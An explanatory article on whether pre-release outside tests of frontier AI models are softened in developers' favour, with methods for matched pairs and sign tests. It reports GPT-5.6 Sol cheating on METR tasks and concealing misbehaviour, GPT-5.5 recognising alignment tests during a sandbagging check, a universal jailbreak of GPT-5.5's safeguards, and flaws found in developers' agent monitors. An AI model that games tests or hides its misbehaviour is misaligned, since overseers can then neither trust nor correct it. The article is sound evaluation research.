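# Do pre-release AI test findings differ systematically from post-release ones in the developer's favour?

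## Who tests models before and after release, and why might early findings be softened?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing a new model, these developers often let outside organisations examine it for dangers. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account can examine it. Both groups study nominally the same model, but only pre-release testers need the developer to grant them access, which it can also take away.

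Critics of this arrangement suspect that pre-release testers soften their findings to stay on good terms with the developer, either by reporting a problem as milder than their own evidence supports or by leaving it out. If they do, pre-release results should make developers look better than post-release results on the same models more often than chance would explain. Checking this takes many pairs of results and some care, because honest testers in a hurry would produce a similar pattern.

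### What the tests measure

Many tests measure dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has models try to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and records how far they get. A high score means the model could help a real attacker.

A developer can also add safeguards to a capable model, such as filters and trained refusals, which testers then try to get past. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards, a single pattern of attack that got forbidden hacking help from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

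Tests of behavioural tendencies measure what a model does of its own accord. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, by creating a situation in which high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. This makes the good score harder to interpret.

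Results like these depend a good deal on the tester's skill and patience. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, retries and fixes to the test setup. Much of this work goes into the scaffold (OpenAI calls it the harness), the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. With a scaffold that stores earlier steps and retries failed ones, a model may finish a task that it never finishes with a simpler scaffold. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the scaffold condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available to the model, so a tester who left that feature out would have underestimated what the model could do.

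Different testers also don't always test the same version of a model. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, as they train a model, and the one an outsider tests may differ from the one the public gets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave its outside tester both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" variant.

### Who does the testing

METR is a nonprofit that measures how far AI models can carry out long, difficult tasks on their own, and it is particularly interested in whether they could automate AI research. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, also test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,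 2026) reports that the two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

Post-release testers are more varied. Academic groups run public models through shared sets of tasks and publish the rankings. Benchmark organisations such as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, do much the same across many models and years. Independent red teams, who attack systems to expose their weaknesses, test the safeguards on products that anyone can buy. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessment still relies on public products and public information. These testers see less, since they usually have no confidential documents or unfiltered record of the model's reasoning, but they can publish without showing the developer a draft.

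The date of a test is only a rough guide to whether the tester is independent of the developer. METR tests models both before and after release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's own results on public models. Even when METR tests an Anthropic model after release, it has an agreement with Anthropic and so is not unaffiliated. It has no such agreement with the developers of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and it lists its tests of those models as work with no company involvement.

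### Who grants access, and who reads the draft

Developers decide who can test their models before release, and usually on what terms. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, that give developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that testers mostly get a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that they can query through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model. Until recently, testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

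METR opens many of its reports with a note on independence, which makes the terms of its evaluations unusually easy to follow. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary that appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text. The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month ran on the same terms. For that evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement.

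OpenAI's terms were stricter. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had accepted the same condition for its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

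The terms of testers' access have since begun to change. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR told its readers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR employee-like access and says METR will publish the results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, calls for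 full editorial control and rules out any reward that depends on the findings.

### The case for suspecting softening

Developers give outside testers access voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues quote safety policies in which Anthropic provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". This is starting to change. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. But neither measure entitles a particular tester to the job, so each organisation still depends on developers choosing it.

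Access is also valuable to evaluators. A group that studies frontier AI but sees only released models always learns about new ones late, and developers hold information that no outsider can reconstruct, such as reports of internal incidents. Some of the benefit is material. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

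A developer can end a tester's access, grant fewer days or a lower usage cap next time, or choose a more agreeable tester. Brundage and colleagues take this last risk seriously enough to propose standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

If all three premises hold, criticising a developer harms the tester. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 that companies give access voluntarily and, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Financial auditing and credit rating have long raised a similar worry, because the firm being examined often picks and pays its examiner.

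The consequences Chan named were short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks, all "downstream of this problem". Chan did not accuse anyone of softening a result, and the article contains no case of a developer dropping a tester over a harsh report. Dependence on developers could still make pre-release results milder without any softening, because testers who cannot risk a quarrel accept poor working conditions and then honestly report the little they had time to find.

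Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the hope of being invited back can shape a finding. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, whose checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the test, so an evaluator with a pending job offer would pass. He points to METR's disclosures for its October assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the funders and former employers that evaluation groups share with the AI industry. This is evidence that testers have a motive to soften findings, but data is needed to show whether they act on it.

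### The replies

METR's first defence is that it takes no payment for this work. That removes the most familiar conflict of interest, but not the one described above, because an unpaid tester can still want access to the next model.

Reputation is a better answer, because a tester has little to offer except its credibility, and public release gives everyone else a chance to check its work. Developers have a stake in that credibility too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supports the company's own judgement about the model's research abilities by adding that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That statement would not help Anthropic if readers thought its testers were unwilling to criticise it. But how much reputation restrains a tester depends on the chance of getting caught, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely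 lets an outsider tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

The strongest reply to the concern about softened findings is that outside testers' critical findings have been made public. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI itself publicised the result. METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and METR announced both exercises in its list of updates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

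After METR's harsh public verdict, Anthropic gave METR its next models to test in June and September, and in October it widened METR's access. In this relationship, at least, public criticism did not lead to a loss of access.

This is only one relationship, and METR is in a strong position because it is well known and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A small evaluation firm waiting for its next contract probably feels more pressure. METR's harshest review also concerned a risk report that Anthropic had already issued, which is less sensitive than bad news about a model just before its launch. Finally, published criticism includes only what testers were willing to publish, and outsiders can't tell how much was left out.

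### Four ways for a report to come out mild

People who accuse testers of softening findings often conflate several things, one of which is softening a number. METR's attempt to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, shows how much room there can be for this. The model kept cheating by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard method, 71 hours with the cheating attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A tester anxious to please the developer could have published only the 11-hour figure, but so could an honest tester following the usual method.

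Softened wording changes how readers interpret the numbers without changing the numbers themselves. The same report lists cheating and the concealment of misbehaviour among the model's faults, then calls OpenAI's detection and sharing of them "a reassuring sign" about its ability to catch worse. A suspicious reader will see this as spin, but METR gave a real argument for it. METR argued that visible faults suggest the developer's monitoring works, and that a later model with far fewer of them might be more worrying. The text alone is not enough to tell whether the suspicion is justified.

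Whether a withheld finding counts as softening by the tester depends partly on who withheld it. Anthropic decided on the October redactions and METR announced them, so they were not softening by the tester. A tester who quietly dropped an awkward result to keep a developer happy would be softening, and the report would not show that anything was missing.

The remaining possibility is that an early result is honest but incomplete. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. METR acknowledged that the tasks were too few and too easy to provide one. It relied instead on the long-run trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. If a later tester showed that it could, METR's conclusion would be wrong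 even though METR had not softened it.

Suppose a pre-release tester reports that a model failed at a hacking task. The tester may have seen a success and left it out, described a near miss as a failure, or run out of time. The published sentence would be the same in each case, and readers would need the tester's private records to know which had happened. A post-release result helps a little, but if a second tester gets the model to succeed, the cause could still be a better scaffold, a different checkpoint or luck.

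Many pairs of pre-release and post-release results provide more evidence than one. Luck makes some early results too mild and others too harsh, so over many pairs it should favour neither side. If pre-release results keep favouring the developer, the cause is systematic. It could still be haste rather than softening, since shorter testing also tends to favour the developer, and distinguishing the two takes further evidence. Pairs also reveal some kinds of softening better than others. Numbers are easy to compare, but differences in wording require somebody's judgement. A withheld finding leaves no pre-release result to compare, so a tester who withheld every serious problem could show no sign of softening.

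## What counts as a matched pair, and which direction is flattering?

A matched pair is one pre-release and one post-release result for the same model on the same measure. In an exact pair, both testers test the same checkpoint on the same tasks, under the same conditions, and score it by the same rule, so the results can differ only because of the testers, the time and effort they spent, or luck.

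Matching tests by model name is not enough, because different models can share a name. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 and the public version in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the preview's score as 76% with limited computing and 88% with far more. The released o3 scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. OpenAI confirmed that these were different models. Anyone who recorded both results under "o3" would have found a large drop after release, although the same organisation ran the same test honestly both times.

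The two findings in a matched pair should also use the same scoring rule. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. One tester could therefore report 20% and another 89% without disagreeing about the model. METR's three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR treated cheating.

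Safeguards also have to be on for both tests or off for both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test what a model can do before safety measures are applied and then, separately, whether the measures work. A model that refuses all hacking requests will score zero on a hacking test whatever its skill. Some pre-release testers get a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse and is never released to the public. Pairing a helpful-only result with a later test of the public product would make the early finding look worse for the developer, and could hide real softening of pre-release findings.

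A researcher should classify a result as pre-release or post-release by the access the tester used, not by its publication date, because many pre-release results come out on launch day or later. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI requires pre-release testers to get approval before they publish, but not outsiders who run their own tests on the deployed model. One organisation could therefore supply both results in a pair. It would still depend on the developer for pre-release access when it wrote the second, so the cleanest pairs have an unaffiliated tester for the post-release result. A developer's own scores should not be used for either result.

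Five groups may test the same popular model after release. If the researcher compares the pre-release hacking score with the highest of the five later scores, the pre-release score will usually look low, even if all six testers are equally good and honest. The researcher should choose a rule in advance, such as taking the median of the later results or the earliest one that qualifies.

### Looser matches

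Sam Donahue, a fellow at the research programme SPAR, has built a grading scheme for a related purpose. SPAR's *How We Built This* defines a matched pair as a developer's own score and an independent evaluator's score for the same model on the same benchmark. Donahue's software checks whether the model variant, benchmark version and method agree. It grades a pair gold if all three agree, silver if one is uncertain and bronze if the methods clearly differ. It discards pairs with different models or benchmarks.

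That scheme suits benchmark scores, but much safety testing produces a written judgement or a result on a private test. Comparing outside testers with one another therefore requires a broader scale.

| Grade | What matches | What the pair can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Checkpoint, tasks, conditions and scoring rule | The direction and size of a difference |
| Same benchmark | Model name and benchmark, with the checkpoint, scaffold or settings different or unknown | Direction, over many pairs |
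| Same ability | The model and the ability, measured with different tests | Direction, if both testers used a common yardstick |
| Same risk | The model and the risk, in two written conclusions | Direction, if independent coders agree on it |

The size of the gap in a same-benchmark pair means little, because a difference in scaffold alone can produce a large gap. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The direction of the gap is still usable if neither side consistently has the better scaffold, but that is a big assumption when one side has more time.

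Same-ability pairs are weaker still. If a model completes 30% of one simulated network attack and 60% of another, the second network may have been easier. The results become comparable if both testers also ran the same older model, or judged the new one against the same danger threshold. If one tester found the new model no better than the older one and the other found it much better, that would be a real disagreement, even though the raw scores are on different scales.

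For pairs at the bottom of the table, a pre-release report might conclude that a model gives novices "limited" help with a dangerous task, while a later one calls the help "substantial". The difference between those words can't be calculated, but a reader can reasonably say which is milder, and that is enough for a same-risk pair.

Softening is least likely to show up in exact pairs. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark once the model is out, so a tester who shaved ten points off a score would run a serious risk of being caught, while choosing a milder adjective carries almost no risk. A study restricted to exact pairs could therefore find no softening even if it occurs in other pairs. Researchers should collect all four grades of pair but count each separately, so that many doubtful pairs don't outweigh a few good ones.

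### High scores, low scores and safeguards

A difference is flattering if the pre-release result makes the developer look better than the post-release result does. That can mean a higher or a lower number, depending on the measure.

On tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score is flattering to the developer, because a finding that its model can help someone make a biological weapon could lead to extra safeguards or a delayed launch. If the pre-release tester reports 20% on such a test and the post-release tester reports 35%, the pre-release result is the more flattering one.

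On a selling point such as mathematics or general reasoning, a high score flatters the developer, and developers put these scores in their launch announcements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares successive versions of one such announcement. OpenAI reported its Astra model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer ARC Prize benchmark, as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI said that such adjustments were normal, and that ARC Prize had itself measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful set-up. The post's score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. A researcher who collects scores from launch posts needs to save a dated copy of each post, because the direction of a pair may depend on which version was used.

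In safeguard tests, a low rate of successful attacks and a long time to the first successful jailbreak both flatter the developer. A low rate of wrongful refusals is also flattering, because filters that are too strict block harmless requests.

The flattering direction must be coded separately, because databases usually record which end of a scale means better performance, and the two can differ. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined published AI test results from many sources into one database, where each metric has a field for whether lower is better. For a hacking benchmark, that field would normally be set to "no", because a model that solves more tasks is better at hacking. But a developer worried about safety findings may prefer the lower score. A program that relied on the field would get the flattering direction wrong for the dangerous-capability tests that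 matter most here.

Some measures have no agreed direction. LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, a vendor's blog post, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5. The drop could be good news, suggesting that the model behaves naturally during tests, but LayerLens reads it as better concealment. Such a measure should stay out of the count unless the coders can agree in advance which reading applies.

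### The hard case of hacking

Cyber skill is both a danger and a product feature. A criminal can use a model that finds software flaws, and a bank will pay for the same model to check its own systems. Classifying cyber benchmarks therefore takes judgment. When Reuel and colleagues used a language model to sort benchmarks into categories by name, it put CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, under software engineering. Human reviewers then added safety as a second category.

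The researcher has to decide whether low or high scores flatter the developer before seeing any scores. Suppose a pre-release tester reports that a model completed four of ten simulated break-ins, and a later tester reports seven. If low scores flatter, the early tester understated a danger, and the difference counts as flattering. If high scores flatter, the early tester undersold the product, and the difference counts as evidence against a bias in the developer's favour. If the direction isn't fixed in advance, a critic could find flattery either way, calling the early result "playing down the risk" or, if the numbers were swapped, "hyping the product".

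Commercial motives complicate the question of which results are flattering, even in a safety report. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results to their own advantage" by choosing which ones to feature and which testers get access. An alarming result advertises a powerful model. If Leicht is right, a developer may welcome a moderately frightening cyber score and worry only about one high enough to trigger expensive safeguards. The flattering direction would then change from higher to lower partway up the scale, and no simple rule would capture it.

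A workable rule is to judge each measure by how its result was used. If the score was used, under the developer's safety policy or in the tester's own report, to decide whether the model needed more safeguards or a later release, a low score is flattering. If the score was used only to advertise the model's performance, a high score is flattering. If it was used for both, the coders mark the measure as contested and leave it out of the main count. Most tests by organisations such as AISI and METR would fall into the first group, because those organisations set out to measure danger, and softening their findings would make a model look less dangerous.

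The researcher should then add the contested pairs back in, first counting low scores as flattering and then high ones. For example, a study might have 40 uncontested pairs, 24 of them flattering, and 10 contested pairs in which the early score was lower 8 times and higher twice. If low scores count as flattering in the contested pairs, the total is 32 of 50, or 64%. If high scores do, it is 26 of 50, or 52%, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. When the result changes this much, the researcher should tell readers that it depends mainly on an opinion about which cybersecurity scores are flattering.

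### A coding rule

The whole procedure could run as follows.

1. One person assembles the pairs and writes a description of each measure and its use, leaving out the scores, the testers' names and the dates.
2. Two coders, working separately, mark each measure as "low flatters", "high flatters" or "contested".
3. The team publishes these directions, along with the threshold for a tie, before anyone compares scores.
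4. A program compares the scores and labels each pair flattering, unflattering or tied.

Written conclusions need a different second step, because the coders have to read the findings themselves. They see the two passages in random order and decide which, if either, makes the developer look better. They shouldn't know which passage came first, but a phrase like "the checkpoint we received" can reveal the order. Someone should remove such clues and then ask the coders to guess the order. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Coders who follow AI closely may also remember famous reports, so people from another field might do this job better.

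The threshold for a tie should reflect the noise in the scores. GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science, has only 198 questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss had average scores from 74% to 80% on it across different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are). The differences were not statistically significant.

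The arithmetic is simple enough. With 198 questions and a score around 77%, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is about 3 percentage points. Two scores differ clearly if the gap exceeds

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. Here that comes to roughly 8 points, so 74% and 80% are a tie. The formula treats the two runs as independent. Both testers use the same questions, which removes some of the noise, so the true threshold is probably a little lower. When Epoch AI compares developers' GPQA scores with its own, it uses a simpler test that allows for the error in only one of the two scores, and this sets a lower bar for calling them different.

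A single threshold for deciding whether two scores differ works badly across benchmarks. A five-point gap is within the noise on GPQA Diamond, but on a test with 10,000 questions and similar scores, any gap above about 1.2 points would be a clear difference. A five-point rule would miss real disagreements there.

Treating small differences as ties can, however, hide a consistent bias. If pre-release testers shaded every result by two points, an 8-point threshold would turn nearly all their GPQA results into ties. Noise should push small differences in both directions equally often, so if many of them lean the same way, that is some evidence of bias. The team should therefore run the count a second time, treating only exactly equal results as ties, and report both counts.

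Finally, the team needs to check that the coders agree by more than luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each coder marks 80 of 100 measures as "low flatters" and the other 20 as "high flatters", and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is about 0.69. For comparison, when two reviewers on Reuel and colleagues' team classified 730 recommendations from the research literature, kappa was between 0.865 and 0.895 on the categories that allowed one label per item. If coders of flattering directions fell far short of that, the likeliest fault would be a vague rule, and the team should rewrite it before looking at any scores.

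### How many pairs exist?

Very few results have a counterpart from another party. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues' database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of those combinations only one party had reported a score. Of the remaining 900 or so, only 180 had results from both the developer and a third party.

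Where several organisations did score the same model on the same metric, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such groups, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. But this is not evidence for or against softening. Their appendix shows that the formula subtracts the lowest score from the highest, so it measures the size of a gap but not which organisation scored higher. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, three organisations' scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the formula would give the same result if the organisations had swapped scores. The comparison also sorts results by who reported them, not by whether the test came before or after release.

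Some of the disagreements may be between scores for different models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the database lists scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two groups may well have tested different ones. When the team checked samples by hand, the name-matching software was right about 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. The software also groups dated versions of a model such as GPT-4o under one name, although it keeps the date in the record. Somebody looking for exact pairs could start from the underlying scores, but would have to redo much of the matching. They would often be unable to finish, because 96.5% of the results lack at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

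Donahue's project lost most of its data in the same way. It drew on almost 7,700 scores from three sources, and SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) counts 194 verified pairs across 447 models. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to be useful. All of these pairs compare a developer's score with an outsider's, so they don't show whether outsiders with early access report milder findings than outsiders without it.

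For that question, the earlier result in each pair has to come from an outside tester, and there aren't many of those results either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% themselves, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly across developers, and in some cases the developer helps to fund the tester. With so few testers, a hundred pairs might reflect the habits of only a handful of organisations.

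Pre-release and post-release tests also tend to measure different things. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* contrasts the safety evaluations by Apollo and METR with the open benchmarks that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run after release. A scheming test from Apollo and a mathematics score from Epoch AI aren't a matched pair at any grade, even for the same model.

METR's list of evaluation reports includes no model evaluated both in partnership and without company involvement. The 12 reports that METR labels as partnerships all cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, while the three with no company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. If the partnership reports turned out milder in tone, we couldn't tell from the list whether the reason was METR's relationship with the two companies or a real difference between American and Chinese models.

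Timing can also make safeguard tests hard to match. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before release but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), could not verify that the final safeguard configuration worked. An attack on the public product therefore has no exact pre-release counterpart, though a researcher could still match it loosely with AISI's earlier result.

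Even when two tests do match, the reports may not contain enough detail to show it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on how fully they described the work, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Researchers need those last two kinds of detail to decide whether a tester was access-dependent and whether two tests ran under the same conditions.

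### Where more pairs could come from

The best place to look for matched pairs is probably the collection of findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard. Because the collection includes written findings as well as scores, it could supply pairs about the same risk that a benchmark database would miss.

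Casper and colleagues built the collection to learn whether companies act on what outsiders find. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response. To turn the collection into matched pairs, someone would have to go back to each report and establish which checkpoint the tester used, on what terms, and whether the model was already public.

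Starting from the 211 adverse findings would bias the result. If a researcher took every adverse post-release finding and looked for an earlier result on the same risk, the later result in each pair would always be adverse, so whenever the two disagreed, the earlier one would nearly always be milder. This would happen whether or not the testers were honest. Starting from adverse pre-release findings would create the opposite bias.

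A fair sample would start with all the pre-release results from outside testers, both mild and harsh, and then look for later results on the same model and measure. The starting list could combine the 166 or so outside evaluations in the system cards with the reports that testers publish themselves. Most of these results will have no match, and the researcher should publish how many, because a few dozen pairs might not be typical of several hundred results.

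## How does a sign test work on matched pairs?

A sign test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that pre-release and post-release results differ only by luck. If so, when the two results in a pair disagree (a discordant pair), the pre-release result is as likely to be worse for the developer as better. The researcher counts the discordant pairs in which the pre-release result is better for the developer, then calculates how often flipping a fair coin once per discordant pair would give a count at least as lopsided. If that would rarely happen, luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

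### From coin flips to a p-value

Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. One is all heads and ten have exactly nine heads, so the probability of nine or more heads is 11/1,024. Nine or more tails would be just as unlikely, so researchers usually double this figure to get the two-sided p-value, 22/1,024 or 0.021. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so nine out of ten pairs favouring the developer would be significant. Eight out of ten would not, because another 45 sequences have exactly eight heads, which raises the p-value to 0.109.

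In general, if there are n discordant pairs and k of them (more than half) point the same way,

p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. Each term divided by 2ⁿ is a probability from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n tosses.

| Discordant pairs | Smallest significant split | Two-sided p | Chance of a significant result if 70% truly flatter |
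| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.031 | 12% |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.021 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.041 | 42% |
| 30 | 21 of 30 | 0.043 | 59% |
| 50 | 33 of 50 | 0.033 | 78% |

A sign test can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level with five or fewer discordant pairs, because even if all five favour the same side, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) faced this limit when comparing versions of AI agents on 60 tasks. A significant result required at least six tasks to change in the same direction, so the test couldn't detect an improvement smaller than 10 percentage points.

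The two-sided test is the safer default because early results could also lean against the developer. Some pre-release testers get helpful-only models, for instance, which could make the findings worse. A one-sided test would miss this because it counts only results that favour the developer. It halves these p-values, so five out of five would be enough for significance at the 5% level, but picking the side after seeing the data doubles the rate of false alarms.

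### Pairs that agree

The sign test leaves out pairs that agree, because they don't favour either direction. This can make the effective sample much smaller than the full one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which video frames to show a model, using 200 questions. The two methods got different results on only 35 questions, which split 18 to 17. With an effective sample of 35, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 8.3 percentage points or more.

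Dropping the ties also hides how common disagreement is. If 18 of 20 discordant pairs favour the developer, the p-value is 0.0004 whether the study contained 60 pairs or 500. But in the larger study, the two findings agreed in 96% of pairs, so the bias would matter much less in practice. Researchers should publish the number of ties beside the p-value.

### How many pairs are enough?

The sign test often misses a real bias when there are few pairs. Suppose 70% of discordant pairs favour the developer, which would be a serious bias. In a sample of 20 discordant pairs, the most likely number favouring the developer is 14, which isn't significant (p = 0.115). A significant result requires at least 15, which would happen only about 42% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect is the test's power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which here requires roughly 50 discordant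 pairs. A milder bias, with 60% of pairs favouring the developer, would require about 200.

Small studies can detect only extreme biases. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, designed a test of whether AI models refuse harmless requests about some Iraqi communities more often than matched requests about others. They calculated that 15 discordant pairs would give 80% power only if the true split were about 84 to 16. With nine, the split would have to be about 91 to 9.

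This matters most when a study finds no evidence of bias. If 10 of 20 discordant pairs are flattering, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 27% to 73%. This even split is therefore compatible with the serious bias just described, and with a serious bias in the opposite direction. Alseelawi and Aljumaily require every finding of "no evidence of an effect" to be reported with the smallest effect the design could have detected. Anyone who reports that pre-release testers show no sign of softening their findings should do the same.

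Running several tests creates the opposite problem, a greater chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests exact, same-benchmark, same-ability and same-risk pairs separately, and the four tests are independent, at least one will be significant by luck about 19% of the time. Holm's correction, which Alseelawi and Aljumaily use, requires the smallest of the four p-values to fall below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next smallest below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. Six out of six would no longer meet the first threshold, nor would seven out of seven (0.016), but eight out of eight (0.008) would.

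### What pairing removes and what it leaves

Suppose three models score 20%, 45% and 70% on a hacking test before release, and 25%, 50% and 75% afterwards. The averages are 45% and 50%. The scores in each group span 50 points, so comparing the groups alone would give little reason to think the 5-point gap was more than luck. Pairing each model's two scores shows that every model scored 5 points higher after release.

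Pairing cancels whatever the two results share, such as the model's ability and the difficulty of the test. It also protects against differences in which models were tested before and after release. If pre-release testers mostly examined strong models and post-release testers mostly weak ones, the group averages would differ even if every tester got identical results on the same model.

AI researchers use the same idea when they compare two models question by question. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The difference is larger when the two models' results are more strongly correlated.

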